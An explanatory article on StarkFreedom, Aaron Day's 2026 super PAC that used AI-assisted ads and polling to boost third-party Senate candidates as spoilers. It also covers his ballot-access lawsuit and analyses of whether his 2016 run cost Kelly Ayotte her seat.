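# StarkFreedom, the New Hampshire super PAC that used AI to back third-party Senate candidates

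## The super PAC, its founder and the election rules behind its plan

StarkFreedom is a New Hampshire super PAC that tried to help Democrats win the U.S. Senate in November 2026 by backing third-party candidates rather than Democrats. Aaron Day, a libertarian activist and entrepreneur, launched it on September 22, 2026. He promised to spend up to $2.5 million on these candidates, and he expected them to take most of their votes from Republicans. According to *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026), Day wanted to punish the Republican Party and planned to use AI for much of the group's work, from polling to legal drafting.

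StarkFreedom is named after John Stark, a general in the Revolutionary War, according to Ballot Access News' *Aaron Day Organizes Stark Freedom PAC and Plans to Spend $2,500,000* (2026). Some outlets write the name as Stark Freedom PAC. Day said on his website that the goal was to cost Republicans the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Spoiler campaigns deployed by political operative who cost the GOP in 2016* (2026).

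### How the plan was supposed to work

StarkFreedom is a super PAC, a type of U.S. political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. Super PACs have been able to do this since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). They may not give money to candidates, but they can make independent expenditures, which openly support or oppose a candidate and must not be coordinated with any candidate or party.

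StarkFreedom therefore did not need its candidates' consent, and they did not need to share its aim. Ted Brown, the Libertarian it promoted in Texas, said he was running to win, not to help Democrats. The ban on coordination also leaves parties some room to influence outside groups. In October, Political Wire's *Democrats Quietly Boost Spoiler Candidates in Key Races* (2026) relayed an Axios report that House Democrats' campaign arm was steering allied super PACs toward minor candidates while staying within the coordination laws. That report concerned House races, not the Senate races StarkFreedom worked on.

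Day's plan depended on plurality voting, the rule in New Hampshire and most other states that the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Suppose a Democrat finishes with 49,000 votes, a Republican with 48,500 and a Libertarian with 2,500. Whether the Libertarian changed the result depends on what his voters would have done if he had not run. If 1,300 of them would have voted Republican, 700 would have voted Democratic and 500 would have stayed home, the Republican would have won by 100 votes. The Libertarian would then be a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes which of the two leading candidates wins. But if 1,100 would have voted Republican, 800 would have voted Democratic and 600 would have stayed home, the Democrat would have won either way.

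Griffiths says the group targets third-party candidates whose vote exceeds the margin between the major parties. A spoiler needs that many votes, but his supporters who would otherwise have voted Republican must also outnumber those who would have voted Democratic by more than the margin. In the example, the Libertarian's vote is five times the margin in both cases, but he is a spoiler in only one.

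The tactic is old. In Homeland Security News Wire's *From 18th‑Century False Ballots to the Second JFK and Double Dan Sullivans*, a political scientist describes John F. Kennedy's first congressional primary, in 1946. Kennedy was running against Joseph Russo, a city councilor, among others, and a Kennedy aide reportedly found a janitor with the same name and paid him to run. The janitor does not count as a spoiler under the definition above, because Kennedy won more votes than the two Russos combined. Republicans have also used third-party candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, a Republican network paid to promote candidates on the left, according to *Republican network funds liberal third-party candidates hoping to hurt the Harris vote* (Slodysko and Merica, 2024).

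### Why a few Senate races mattered

Republicans held the Senate 53 to 47 going into the election. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to win a majority, as ETV Bharat's *Former US Sen. John E. Sununu To Face US Rep. Chris Pappas* (2026) noted after the New Hampshire primaries of September 8. A gain of three would have produced a 50–50 tie, which the Republican vice president could break. A small shift of votes in two or three close states could therefore decide which party controlled the chamber.

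Democrats already held the New Hampshire seat and, if they lost it, would have needed to gain five others to win a Senate majority. The incumbent, Jeanne Shaheen, was retiring. Chris Pappas, a Democratic congressman, faced John E. Sununu, a Republican former senator endorsed by President Donald Trump.

Forecasts of that race differed when StarkFreedom launched. The Cook Political Report, which rates the competitiveness of elections, had moved it to "toss-up" on September 15. A Rasmussen poll of 1,000 likely voters, taken September 8–10, had Pappas ahead of Sununu by 45% to 34%, with Day at 4% and Edmond Laplante of the Constitution Party, a small right-wing party, at 2%. A candidate with 2% could affect the outcome of a race as close as Cook expected, but on Rasmussen's figures Sununu would have trailed even if all of Day's and Laplante's supporters had switched to him.

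### Aaron Day before StarkFreedom

Day spent years inside Republican politics before he turned against the party's candidates. He is a former chairman of the Republican Liberty Caucus of New Hampshire, a group of libertarian-minded Republicans, and a former executive director of the Free State Project, which encourages libertarians to move to the state, according to a New York Sun article excerpted in EIN Presswire's *An Independent ‘Spoiler’ Candidate Sues To Get On U.S. Senate Ballot*. The Sun put the number of these "Free Staters" at between 7,000 and 10,000. Day told the paper that his base was disillusioned Trump supporters, not Free Staters.

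In 2016 Day ran for the Senate as an independent and received nearly 18,000 votes. The Republican incumbent, Kelly Ayotte, lost to the Democrat Maggie Hassan by 1,017 votes. Day took credit for the defeat and said at the time that he had run to unseat Ayotte, according to *Would-be independent candidate for NH Senate sues to get on November ballot* (2026) from NHPR, New Hampshire's public radio network.

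The Washington Examiner's *Meet Aaron Day, the 2016 spoiler who could sink Senate GOP hopes* reports that he later lost the 2018 Libertarian primary for governor and ran a write-in campaign for president as a Republican in 2024. He ran for president to protest central bank digital currencies, electronic money that a central bank such as the Federal Reserve would issue.

Ballot Access News called Day a former Libertarian Party nominee for the Senate in its September article on StarkFreedom, but this is most likely a mistake, perhaps a confusion between his libertarian views and the party. NHPR describes his 2016 campaign as independent, and the only Libertarian contest in the Washington Examiner's account is the 2018 primary for governor, which he lost. Redpath's *Aaron Day Prevails with US District Court Order* (2026), published on the Ballot Access News site three weeks before the September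 article, describes him as a libertarian activist running as an independent in 2026.

His reasons changed between the two Senate campaigns. He told the Washington Examiner in January 2026 that in 2016 he had still thought he could push the Republican Party toward liberty, but that he no longer believed it. His new cause was opposing "technocracy," by which he meant rule by technical experts through surveillance and digital control. He blamed Sununu for supporting the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that followed the September 11 attacks, and for the passage of REAL ID, a set of federal identity-card standards, while Sununu was in Congress. The charge is only partly fair, because Sununu opposed the REAL ID requirements and later sought stronger civil-liberty protections under the Patriot Act.

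Day had not yet decided to run. He had several hundred names on an email list and a handful of would-be volunteers, but he was already predicting that Sununu would lose if 2% or 3% of voters chose Day. By the spring he put the chance of a campaign at 99%. He said in the Washington Examiner's *Third-party spoiler threatens to upend New Hampshire Senate race* that only a complete reversal of Trump's cryptocurrency policy would stop him. He objected in particular to the GENIUS Act of 2025, the country's first major cryptocurrency law.

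### The fight over the New Hampshire ballot

Day filed his candidacy on June 10, 2026. Secretary of State David Scanlan, the state's chief election official, rejected it the next day. Day had moved from Bedford to Nashua without registering to vote at his new address, and New Hampshire requires candidates to be registered voters where they live. He registered in Nashua that same day and filed again on June 12. Scanlan's office rejected the second filing, saying that a registration takes effect only after local officials meet to approve it. The filing period closed on June 13, before they could do so.

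Day complained that this made eligibility depend on a town board's calendar. He argued that under the state's reading, nobody who moved to Nashua after June 2 could have run for the Senate that year, whatever steps they took. The state's Ballot Law Commission sided with Scanlan 4–1 on June 29, with its chairman, Brad Cook, dissenting, according to NHPR's *NH Ballot Law Commission rejects independent's appeal to run for U.S. Senate* (2026).

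By then Day had also sued Scanlan in federal court, where he argued more broadly that no state could require a Senate candidate to be a registered voter, however quickly it processed the forms. The U.S. Constitution requires a senator to be at least 30 years old, to have been a citizen for at least nine years and to live in the state at the time of the election. It does not require voter registration. Day had a strong precedent in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down state-imposed term limits for members of Congress because states may not add to the Constitution's qualifications. The magistrate judge, Andrea Johnstone, asked both sides to address that case in their briefs.

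The state's lawyers answered that the registration rule was procedural, like the requirement that independents collect 3,000 signatures. They said states may impose such rules to keep elections orderly. Connecticut Public's *Federal court hears arguments as Aaron Day seeks to get on ballot* (2026) reported that at the July 15 hearing, an assistant attorney general warned that without the rule, a candidate with several homes could wait until the last moment to choose which race to enter. He added that Day could still run as a write-in. Day replied that a write-in campaign was no real substitute for a place on the ballot. The state's concern about candidates with several homes has more force for offices tied to a district than for the Senate, where every voter in the state has the same contest on the ballot.

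On August 13, Johnstone recommended that the court rule for Day, according to Connecticut Public's *Independent candidate gets preliminary win* (2026). Day had represented himself, using AI to help prepare his briefs. On August 31, District Judge Landya McCafferty ordered Scanlan to accept Day's declaration and put him on the ballot if he was otherwise eligible. In a two-page order described in NHPR's *Judge clears way for independent U.S. Senate candidate* (2026), she ruled that states may set procedures and require candidates to show some level of public support, but may not add requirements about candidates' personal characteristics, which she said included voter registration.

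After the victory, Day left the race, and the state asked McCafferty to dismiss the case as moot. She did so on November 17 after Day raised no objection. Winger (2026) argues in *U.S. District Court in New Hampshire Grants State’s Motion to Dismiss* that the case was not moot, because the same dispute can recur at future elections and the Supreme Court allowed for that in *Moore v. Ogilvie*. The constitutional question remains open, and another candidate may have to litigate it again.

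### From ultimatum to withdrawal

In the second half of August, while waiting for the final order, Day gave Trump ten days to meet demands on cryptocurrency and the military draft and to fire Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Otherwise, he told the Washington Examiner (*Independent gives Trump 10 days to fire Lutnick*), he would go ahead with a campaign that he predicted would make Sununu lose. He said he had collected nearly 5,000 petitions, well over the number the state required. After McCafferty's order, he announced that he would file his papers on September 2.

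He then withdrew, although he had enough valid signatures to qualify. The exact date is unclear, but the Rasmussen poll of September 8–10 still included him, and by September 23 Griffiths was quoting him as saying he was not in the race.

Day told the news site Semafor that he stepped aside because Republicans and the Trump administration had not kept commitments made during talks, according to Raw Story's summary of the interview. He gave no details, and the White House declined to comment. His explanation is puzzling, because broken promises would seem to be a reason to carry out the threat. Day may have left the race in return for those commitments and launched StarkFreedom when they were not kept, but no one has confirmed that any such deal existed.

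Day backed Laplante, a mechanic and Marine Corps veteran from Richmond who chairs the Constitution Party of New Hampshire. Laplante had qualified for the ballot on his own. His platform, which he described in NHPR's *Conversations with the candidates* (2026), was that Congress should use only the powers the Constitution lists. For example, he considered medical care for veterans a federal duty but would have left civilian health care to the states. He said little about the subjects Day had campaigned on, and he spoke warmly of his conversations with Paige Beauchemin, a Democrat.

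Day gave his supporters a practical reason to switch to Laplante. New Hampshire recognizes a political organization as a party if its candidate for governor or senator wins at least 4% of the vote. Day added his own 4% in the Rasmussen poll to Laplante's 2% and argued that the Constitution Party could earn a ballot line for 2028. Laplante could have reached 4% without all of Day's supporters, but Day was assuming that the poll was right and that his supporters would take his advice.

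### The candidates and the money

The reported number of races StarkFreedom entered rose from four to eight over three weeks. On September 23 Griffiths reported four competitive Senate races, with New Hampshire as the first test. A day later Ballot Access News reported a plan to support six nominees, four Libertarians and two from the Constitution Party. By October 14 the number was eight, according to Everett's *Why one spoiler candidate is now trying to replicate his work nationwide* (2026), the Semafor article that Raw Story summarized. The October list adds Minnesota and South Carolina to the six September states, so the group seems to have expanded its plans. The increase from four to six within a day could be a real change or a difference in how the two outlets understood the announcement.

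| State | Party | Candidate named in the coverage | Earliest list that includes the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Constitution | Edmond Laplante | Griffiths, September 23 |
| Michigan | Constitution | None | Ballot Access News, September 24 |
| Iowa | Libertarian | None | Ballot Access News, September 24 |
| Kansas | Libertarian | None | Ballot Access News, September 24 |
| Ohio | Libertarian | None | Ballot Access News, September 24 |
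| Texas | Libertarian | Ted Brown | Ballot Access News, September 24 |
| South Carolina | Libertarian | Kasie Whitener | Raw Story, October 14 |
| Minnesota | Not given | None | Raw Story, October 14 |

Democrats were defending New Hampshire, Michigan and Minnesota, and Republicans held the other five seats on the list, so the plan was both to protect Democratic seats and to try to flip Republican ones.

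The promised $2.5 million stayed the same as the list of races grew. Divided evenly, it comes to $625,000 a race for four races and about $312,000 for eight. For comparison, a super PAC with backing from OpenAI's co-founder spent $877,000 on advertising in a single Republican House primary in Montana, according to the Los Angeles Times. Day was betting that he could spend less, because lifting a minor candidate by a few points should cost far less than winning an election. He planned to buy cheap digital ads, many of them made with AI, and acknowledged that the total might be below $2.5 million.

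Day promised $2.5 million, but neither his actual spending nor the source of the money is publicly established. Super PACs must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance, and report their donors and spending to it. News coverage and searches for StarkFreedom by name turn up no FEC registration, donor list, total of receipts or spending report, though the commission's own database may hold filings that the coverage missed. When a reader of Ballot Access News asked whether the group really had $2.5 million, the article's author replied that it did but gave no source. Raw Story describes ads that the group produced for the races in New Hampshire, South Carolina and Texas.

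## The arguments for and against backing a candidate to make another lose

Day said openly that he wanted Republicans to lose. "I did it deliberately to knock her out," he said of Ayotte after the 2016 race, according to Valley News (2026). Connecticut Public reported that his 2026 campaign website had a "Stop Sununu" section with many attack ads. But he did not accept that the tactic was wrong. "You call it a spoiler campaign, I call it holding Republicans accountable," he told Semafor in October, in an interview that Raw Story summarized.

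### Making Republicans pay

Day's argument concerns voters who are unhappy with one party but would never vote for the other. He was an example himself, telling the Washington Examiner that he had never voted for Trump or for a Democrat. Republican leaders lose nothing by ignoring a libertarian who complains about surveillance and cryptocurrency rules but votes Republican every November. His complaints start to matter when he is willing to vote for someone else, and a third-party candidate lets him do that without voting Democratic. If the party loses a Senate seat that way, it has a reason to treat him better next time.

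Day said in July that "sitting this one out" to repair the party from within was becoming a mainstream idea among Republicans, according to the New York Sun article excerpted in EIN Presswire's *ICYMI — NY Sun*. He mentioned the commentator Tucker Carlson and two Republicans who had fallen out with Trump, Thomas Massie and Marjorie Taylor Greene. The Sun suggested that Day's antiwar and pro-cryptocurrency platform could attract Republicans upset by Massie's loss in Kentucky or by the war in Iran.

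Such a threat works best when the other side knows how to avoid the punishment. In his August ultimatum to Trump, Day made specific demands about cryptocurrency, the draft and Lutnick. StarkFreedom's purpose was vaguer. Day created the group with his wife, Eileen, over promises he believed Republicans had failed to keep, according to Independent Political Report's *Former New Hampshire Independent Senate Candidate Launches Group Supporting Third Party Candidates* (2026). He did not elaborate when Semafor asked about the broken commitments, so a Republican candidate in Kansas or Ohio would have had trouble working out how to avoid being targeted.

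Day had also tried this once before, in 2016. Ayotte lost, but ten years later Day said he had been naive to think he could influence the Republican Party. One defeat may not be enough to change a party, especially when its leaders can blame a 1,017-vote loss on many other things. In January 2026 Day said he no longer believed in reforming the party, but in July he was talking about its "internal repair."

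Day told Semafor that his larger aim was to check Trump through gridlock, which would not depend on Republicans learning anything. He thought gridlock would stop legislation he disliked, such as a crypto market-structure bill, which sets the rules for trading digital assets and decides which federal agencies enforce them. A Democratic Senate majority could keep such a bill from coming to a vote. Day could also work for a victory by Pappas, whom he had called a "party line technocrat," without liking the Democrats' program, because a Republican president could veto it.

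But gridlock also keeps existing laws in place. The GENIUS Act, the Patriot Act and REAL ID were already law, and a deadlocked Congress would be unlikely to repeal any of them. Day also could not count on Democrats to oppose cryptocurrency legislation, since the GENIUS Act had passed with votes from both parties. He did get the divided government he wanted, whatever part his group played in it. Democrats regained control of Congress on November 3, according to Watermark Out News' *Chris Pappas becomes 1st openly gay man elected to US Senate* (2026). The effect on the crypto bill will become clear only after the new Congress meets in January.

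### Why a few points might be cheap

New Hampshire shows why Day's bet on cheap gains was plausible. He won nearly 18,000 votes there in 2016, or 2.4% of the roughly 750,000 cast. A candidate needs about 375,000 votes to win a two-way race of that size, but a super PAC needs to persuade only about 15,000 people to add two points to a minor candidate's share. If StarkFreedom had divided its $2.5 million evenly among eight states, it would have had about $21 for each of those votes.

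The calculation looks much worse in a large state. Texas has more than twenty times New Hampshire's population, so two percentage points there would take far more votes, and an even share of the money would come to only a dollar or two per vote.

Persuading a Republican voter to switch to a Libertarian also helps the Democrat only half as much as persuading that voter to switch to the Democrat, because it cuts the Republican's lead by one vote instead of two. Day's method is therefore the better use of money only if disaffected Republicans are at least twice as easy to move to a third party as to the Democrats. That may well be true of people who, like Day, have never voted for a Democrat, but he offered no evidence for it.

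### What the Constitution Party could gain

Minor parties have their own reasons to welcome the help. Laplante's place on the New Hampshire ballot gave the Constitution Party a chance to reach the 4% of the vote needed for state recognition, as Independent Political Report's *Ed Laplante Qualifies for New Hampshire U.S. Senate Ballot* (2026) noted. Recognition would spare its next nominees the petition Laplante had to circulate, which required 1,500 valid signatures from each of the state's two congressional districts. But recognition depends only on the preceding election, so the party would have to reach 4% again to stay recognized.

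Day added his own 4% in the September Rasmussen poll to Laplante's 2%, which meant that Laplante needed only half of Day's supporters to reach 4%. But in a poll of 1,000 likely voters, those shares are only 40 and 20 respondents. Sampling error alone could put Laplante's real support almost a point higher or lower. If it was 1%, he would have needed three-quarters of Day's supporters.

Day also assumed that his supporters would treat Laplante as a substitute. But Laplante had said little about Day's main issues. Some supporters may have liked Day in particular, and others may have picked him only because he wasn't one of the two major candidates. With Day gone, they could return to Sununu, choose Pappas or stay home.

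Even if the calculation was right, Laplante's party and StarkFreedom had somewhat different goals. Every vote counts toward the 4% the party needed for recognition, including votes from people who would otherwise have backed Pappas. Those votes would have worked against StarkFreedom, which needed Laplante to take more from Sununu than from Pappas. The party could also win recognition even if the race was not close enough for Laplante to affect who won. Laplante therefore had a good reason to accept Day's help even if he did not care who won the seat.

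Some independents defend spoilers more generally. The Independent Center, a nonprofit that studies and organizes independent voters, wants people to see a spoiler as "a force for positive disruption" that makes Washington more accountable (*Join us in Spoiling the Partisan Plot*). Day uses similar language, but the center also aims to elect a handful of independents to the House, according to Michigan Public's *An independent effort says AI is the secret to topple 2-party power* (2025). In a closely divided House, a few independents could bargain with both parties, while a Libertarian who loses with 3% of the vote can't bargain with either after the election. Day's approach therefore gives minor-party voters influence only through a major party's fear of losing again.

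### Candidates as tools

Griffiths wrote that StarkFreedom was endorsing third-party candidates to leverage them, not to support them. Ted Brown, the Texas Libertarian, told Semafor he was "running to defeat the corrupt two-party system," but StarkFreedom wanted him to take votes from the Republican, Ken Paxton, so that the Democrats would gain a seat.

In Day's defense, the ads called Brown the "voice of Texas," and a candidate with little money benefits from such publicity whatever the sponsor's motive. Day was also open about his goal, so StarkFreedom did not need to deceive Brown. People with different aims often cooperate in politics.

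But Brown had no say over the ads and no power to stop them. A PAC can even promote a candidate who has quit, as one did in a 2024 House race in Minnesota. Thomas Bowman, a minor-party conservative, suspended his campaign and endorsed the Republican, Joe Teirab. He said he had realized he was a "pawn" for Democrats, after the Associated Press reported that Democratic consultants and donors had paid to get him on the ballot. A left-wing PAC still promoted him with an ad that praised his refusal of a COVID vaccine and didn't mention that he had quit, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Left-Wing PACs Linked to Jeffries, Pelosi Spend Big Boosting Libertarian Candidates*.

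StarkFreedom is not known to have done anything like that. Laplante qualified for the ballot on his own, and Brown was still running when the ads appeared. But the Minnesota case shows that a sponsor can remain interested in promoting a candidate after the candidate has stopped campaigning. The shared goal that justified the help can disappear, and the law lets the sponsor decide whether to stop.

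### Voters who may get the party they like less

If the race is close, voters who prefer Laplante, then Sununu, then Pappas may elect Pappas, their last choice, by voting for Laplante. The ads that Raw Story describes did not dwell on that risk. In New Hampshire, they attacked Sununu over the Wall Street bailout, which is a reason to reject him, without explaining what might happen if voters did.

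Some of Day's supporters understood the risk and accepted it. Terese Bastarache, a leader of a libertarian social media group in New Hampshire, said months before the June filing deadline that she was prepared to back Day if Republicans nominated Sununu. She did not want the seat to go to "a far-left loon," she told the Washington Examiner, "but there actually is a line in the sand." A voter can reasonably accept a worse result in one election if she thinks that endless compromise would be worse for her.

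Bastarache's case also shows a weakness in the plan. She said she would not be able to fill in the bubble next to Sununu's name. If she would have left the Senate race blank without Day, her vote for him took nothing from Sununu. The voters most determined to punish a party may already have stopped voting for it. To change a result, Day had to win over people who would otherwise have voted Republican, and they would have the most to regret if a Democrat won.

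Republicans also had an answer to people like Bastarache. She was willing to accept Scott Brown, the former senator running against Sununu in the primary. But in January Brown trailed Pappas by double digits, while Sununu trailed him narrowly, and a Republican operative told the Examiner that only Sununu could beat Pappas. To satisfy her, the party would have had to nominate the candidate more likely to lose. Parties sometimes ignore a group of voters because pleasing them would drive away a larger group, and a party in that position has no good option when threatened with a spoiler.

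### What the two parties said

In January, Sununu's campaign responded to Day by saying that only Sununu and Pappas had a chance to win. This was true, but Day had not claimed that he could win, so it did not address his point. The campaign was in effect telling voters not to waste their votes, and that advice works only on people who care which of the two wins.

Democrats had made the same argument in 2024, when Republicans were promoting Jill Stein and Cornel West, two left-wing candidates for president. In the Democratic National Committee's *GOP Operatives Prop Up Jill Stein and Cornel West as Spoilers*, senior adviser Mary Beth Cahill said only two candidates had a path to victory. She accused Republicans of "playing games with our democracy" and promised to "hold spoiler campaigns accountable."

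Ray Buckley, the chairman of the New Hampshire Democratic Party, took a friendlier view in July 2026, telling the Sun that Day would give libertarian-minded voters "a place to voice their frustration" with Sununu and that efforts to keep Day off the ballot would only strengthen his case. Buckley was talking about Day's own candidacy, two months before StarkFreedom existed. His position and Cahill's are compatible if the objection is only to one party propping up candidates on the other side, secretly or openly. But left-wing voters were also frustrated in 2024, and by Buckley's reasoning they had the same right to say so. Pappas's campaign twice declined to comment on Day.

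By October, Republicans were worried about New Hampshire but doubted that Day's efforts would matter in other states, according to Raw Story's summary of the Semafor article. The party's Senate campaign committee and the Senate Leadership Fund, a large Republican super PAC, declined to comment. Everett, who wrote the article, said he was skeptical too, but noted that small shifts could matter in such tight races. The doubts made sense, because StarkFreedom was promising a modest sum for eight states and its candidates were polling very low. If the doubts were correct, Day's plan would also give Republicans no reason to make concessions, since the group could not hurt them.

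A few politicians criticized both parties. Rob Sand, the Democratic nominee for governor of Iowa, said, "Both parties are doing it and neither party should be doing it," according to Freedom Bunker. Fox News had asked him about Alaska, where Democratic operatives were accused of recruiting a candidate with the same name as the Republican senator. StarkFreedom was active in Iowa, but Sand was not talking about it. His remark would apply to Day if he objects to any effort to elect one candidate by promoting another, but not if he objects only to tricking voters with a confusing name, because Day was open about what he was doing.

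Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, made a similar complaint in June about groups that meddle in the other party's primaries. He called such spending "as prevalent as it is awful" on both sides, according to Axios' *GOP sparks fury with apparent meddling in Democratic primaries* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, told Republicans to "stay the Hell out of our races." Four months later, House Democrats' own campaign arm was reportedly steering allied super PACs toward minor candidates. Meddling in a primary is arguably worse, since it can leave a party with a nominee it would not have chosen, but in both cases outsiders promote one candidate to help another.

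### Day's use of AI

Day's use of AI attracted less criticism than his aim, though it seems at odds with his views. In January he told the Washington Examiner that technocracy was an existential threat to society and to "free will itself," and that AI was making the threat worse. Eight months later he launched a group that planned to use AI for much of its work. He does not appear to have publicly explained how he reconciles the two.

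Day came closest to answering this in an email he sent to supporters in August, after the magistrate judge sided with him in his ballot lawsuit. According to Connecticut Public, he wrote that New Hampshire had career prosecutors and unlimited resources. "I had a laptop. No lawyers. No law firm. My legal team was AI." This suggests that Day objected to governments and experts using technology to control people, but not to a private citizen using it to fight back. On that reading, the lawsuit was consistent with his principles, because AI let him do without the experts he would otherwise have had to hire.

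The defense is weaker for StarkFreedom's ads. The state's lawyers could answer Day's briefs, and two judges checked his arguments before he won, but voters who see an AI-generated ad on their phones have no such protection. Using AI to study public opinion and then produce messages that move a few percent of voters is also a small-scale version of what a critic of technocracy might be expected to fear. Day could reasonably reply that all campaigns try to persuade people and that voters remain free to ignore him, but that reply would also excuse much of the technology he warns about.

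Day had run as a spoiler in 2016 without AI, so the tactic did not require it. Adam Brandon, a senior adviser at the Independent Center, told NPR that his group's effort to elect independents would be impossible without AI. Day made the more modest claim that AI would help him use his tactic in several states instead of one.

Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether third-party votes come from Republicans, rather than from Democrats or people who would have stayed home. The second is how much AI added to what a small group could already do with cheap ads. The third is whether it is fair to promote one candidate in order to defeat another, and whether being open about that aim is enough to make it fair.

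## Whether third-party votes come from Republicans

A short formula shows how lopsided a third-party candidate's support must be for him to be a spoiler. Suppose he gets t votes. Without him, a share r of his voters would choose the Republican and a share d would choose the Democrat. The rest would pick another minor candidate, leave the race blank or stay home. Removing him therefore gives the Republican r × t more votes and the Democrat d × t more. If the Democrat won by a margin of M votes, the result changes only if

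t × (r − d) > M

Because r − d cannot be more than 1, a candidate must win more votes than the margin, the target Griffiths reported, to be a spoiler. If he barely reaches that target, he is a spoiler only if practically all of his voters would otherwise have voted Republican. If he wins twice the margin, r must exceed d by more than 50 percentage points, and if he wins ten times the margin, by more than 10 points. If his voters prefer the Democrat, every vote he adds makes a Democratic win less likely.

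StarkFreedom's effect is harder to show than a candidate's. Laplante was on the ballot anyway, so the group could take credit only for the votes its ads added. If he would have won 2% without the ads and won 3% with them, the group added one percentage point. The formula also assumes that nothing else in the campaign changes. An ad attacking Sununu might persuade a Republican to stay home, which would help Pappas without adding a vote for Laplante.

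### Did Day cost Ayotte her seat?

In 2016 Hassan received 354,649 votes, Ayotte 353,632, Day 17,742 and the Libertarian Brian Chabot 12,597, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Senate election in New Hampshire, 2016*. Hassan's margin of 1,017 votes was 5.7% of Day's total. Ayotte would therefore have won without Day in the race if his voters had favored her over Hassan by about 6 percentage points. For example, if 30% of them had voted for Ayotte, 24% for Hassan and the rest for Chabot or nobody, Ayotte would have won by about 50 votes.

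Chabot's vote was also larger than the margin. He was a spoiler if his voters preferred Ayotte to Hassan by a little over 8 points. Both men could have been spoilers, because removing either one might have changed the result. Gun-control groups also claimed credit, giving The Trace (2016) data that they said showed their attacks on Ayotte had decided the race. Several of these claims could be true at once because the election was so close.

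Day said he believed most of his votes were conservative, according to NHPR's *Independent Senate Candidate Ran to Spoil Ayotte's Chances, Claims Success*. His best evidence came from two recounts he was involved in, where he said 85% of the ballots he reviewed were straight Republican tickets except for a vote for him, according to Reason's *Free Staters Seem to Have Cost the Republicans a Senate Seat*. If those ballots were typical, his case is strong, because Ayotte needed only about a quarter of the straight-ticket Republicans to win, even if the other 15% of his voters had all chosen Hassan, as long as the remaining Republicans did not vote for Hassan.

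But this was not a random sample, and Day is the only source for the figure. The voters had also rejected Ayotte while supporting Republicans for every other office, so some of them might have refused to vote for her anyway.

Day had no campaign website and said he spent nothing, but someone sent Republican voters three anonymous mailers that presented him as more conservative than Ayotte on health care, the environment and guns. Day said he had nothing to do with them. Any votes the mailers won him would have come mostly from Republicans, but no one measured their effect.

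Kathy Sullivan, a Democratic National Committee member from Manchester, thought Day had split the Libertarian vote with Chabot. She noted that Libertarians in the state tended to get around 30,000 votes. Day and Chabot together had 30,339, and the Libertarian candidate for governor had 31,243, according to P2016's *New Hampshire*. The similar totals do not show that the same people cast the votes. Even if Sullivan was mostly right, Day could have been a spoiler. If 90% of his voters would have chosen Chabot without him in the race, 8% Ayotte and 2% Hassan, Ayotte would have won.

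Jason Sorens, the political scientist who founded the Free State Project, compared Day's votes with the presidential results in each town. Reason's *More Data Supporting Idea that New Hampshire Free Stater Independent Aaron Day* reported his finding that Day got about one extra vote for every 20 extra Trump votes. Day's vote had no statistically significant link to the vote for Gary Johnson, the Libertarian presidential candidate. Chabot got one extra vote for every four extra Johnson votes, but only one for every 80 extra Trump votes. Sorens concluded that almost all of Day's support came from Republicans and that Ayotte would probably have won by about 15,000 votes without him.

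Miscellany Blue's *Did independent Aaron Day single-handedly derail Sen. Kelly Ayotte’s reelection bid?* compared Day's share of the vote in each town with its presidential votes in 2008 and 2012, and found no correlation. Day won 3.1% in heavily Republican New Ipswich and 3.0% in a strongly Democratic ward of Keene. Both analyses could be right, because Trump's strongest towns were not always those where earlier Republicans had done best. Dante Scala, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, suggested that Day's supporters might have been discontented Trump voters.

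Town results cannot show how individuals voted. If Day did well in towns where Trump did well, Day's voters may have been Trump supporters or other people in those towns. Working out individual behavior from group totals, which political scientists call ecological inference, can give badly wrong answers.

Sorens's estimate of 15,000 votes is especially doubtful. For Ayotte to win by that much, her share of Day's voters would have had to exceed Hassan's by about 90 points. Sorens compared the estimate with the margin of Chris Sununu, the Republican who won the governor's race that year, and suggested that Ayotte had lost Republicans who voted for Trump and Sununu. But Sununu received only 408 more votes than Ayotte, while Hassan received 17,060 more than Colin Van Ostern, the Democratic candidate for governor. Voters may have moved in both directions without changing the totals much. Still,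 Ayotte seems to have lost where Sununu won mainly because Hassan was a stronger opponent than Van Ostern. Sorens acknowledged that there was no way to test whether Day's voters would have chosen Ayotte.

A late poll, American Research Group's *2016 US Senate Ballot* (2016), left out Day and offered only Ayotte and Hassan. Ayotte led by 49% to 46%, but a three-point lead among 600 likely voters is well within sampling error, so the poll is weak evidence of who would have won without Day. In the same poll, 7% of Republicans chose Hassan, so a Republican who disliked Ayotte did not necessarily prefer her to Hassan.

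It is reasonable to infer that Ayotte lost her seat because Day ran, but this has not been established. His voters would have had to favor her by only about 6 points, and the limited evidence suggests that they leaned Republican. However, no known survey asked enough Day voters what they would have done if he had not run.

### What other third-party voters would have done

Most research on voters' second choices concerns presidential elections. In 1992, Ross Perot won 18.9% of the vote as an independent, and Bill Clinton defeated President George H. W. Bush. In *The Vote-Stealing and Turnout Effects of Ross Perot*, Lacy and Burden (1999) studied 1,471 people from a national election survey, including 225 Perot voters. Their statistical model used each person's party, ideology, background and opinions to estimate the chance that they would choose each candidate or not vote. They then removed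 Perot from the model and recalculated the chances.

The model predicted that 44.1% of Perot's voters would have chosen Clinton, 36.1% would have chosen Bush and 19.8% would have stayed home. An earlier model by Michael Alvarez and Jonathan Nagler did not include staying home, and it divided Perot's voters almost evenly between the two candidates. Lacy and Burden argued that many Perot voters who preferred Bush to Clinton would not have voted at all, because they were unhappy with Bush's handling of the economy. The same could be true of the angry Republicans whom Day hoped to attract.

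Lacy and Burden ran the model without the option of staying home and then with it, and the choice changed the result. Clinton led Bush by 16.6 points in the survey. With Perot removed, Clinton's lead fell to 8.6 points in the first version and rose to 23.2 points in the second. Perot therefore seemed to have hurt Bush in the first version and Clinton in the second.

The size of the second effect is uncertain. Moving only Perot's voters to their predicted second choices would have added about two of the seven points to Clinton's lead. The rest came from recalculating everyone else's choices. The survey also greatly overstated Clinton's lead, which was less than six points in the election.

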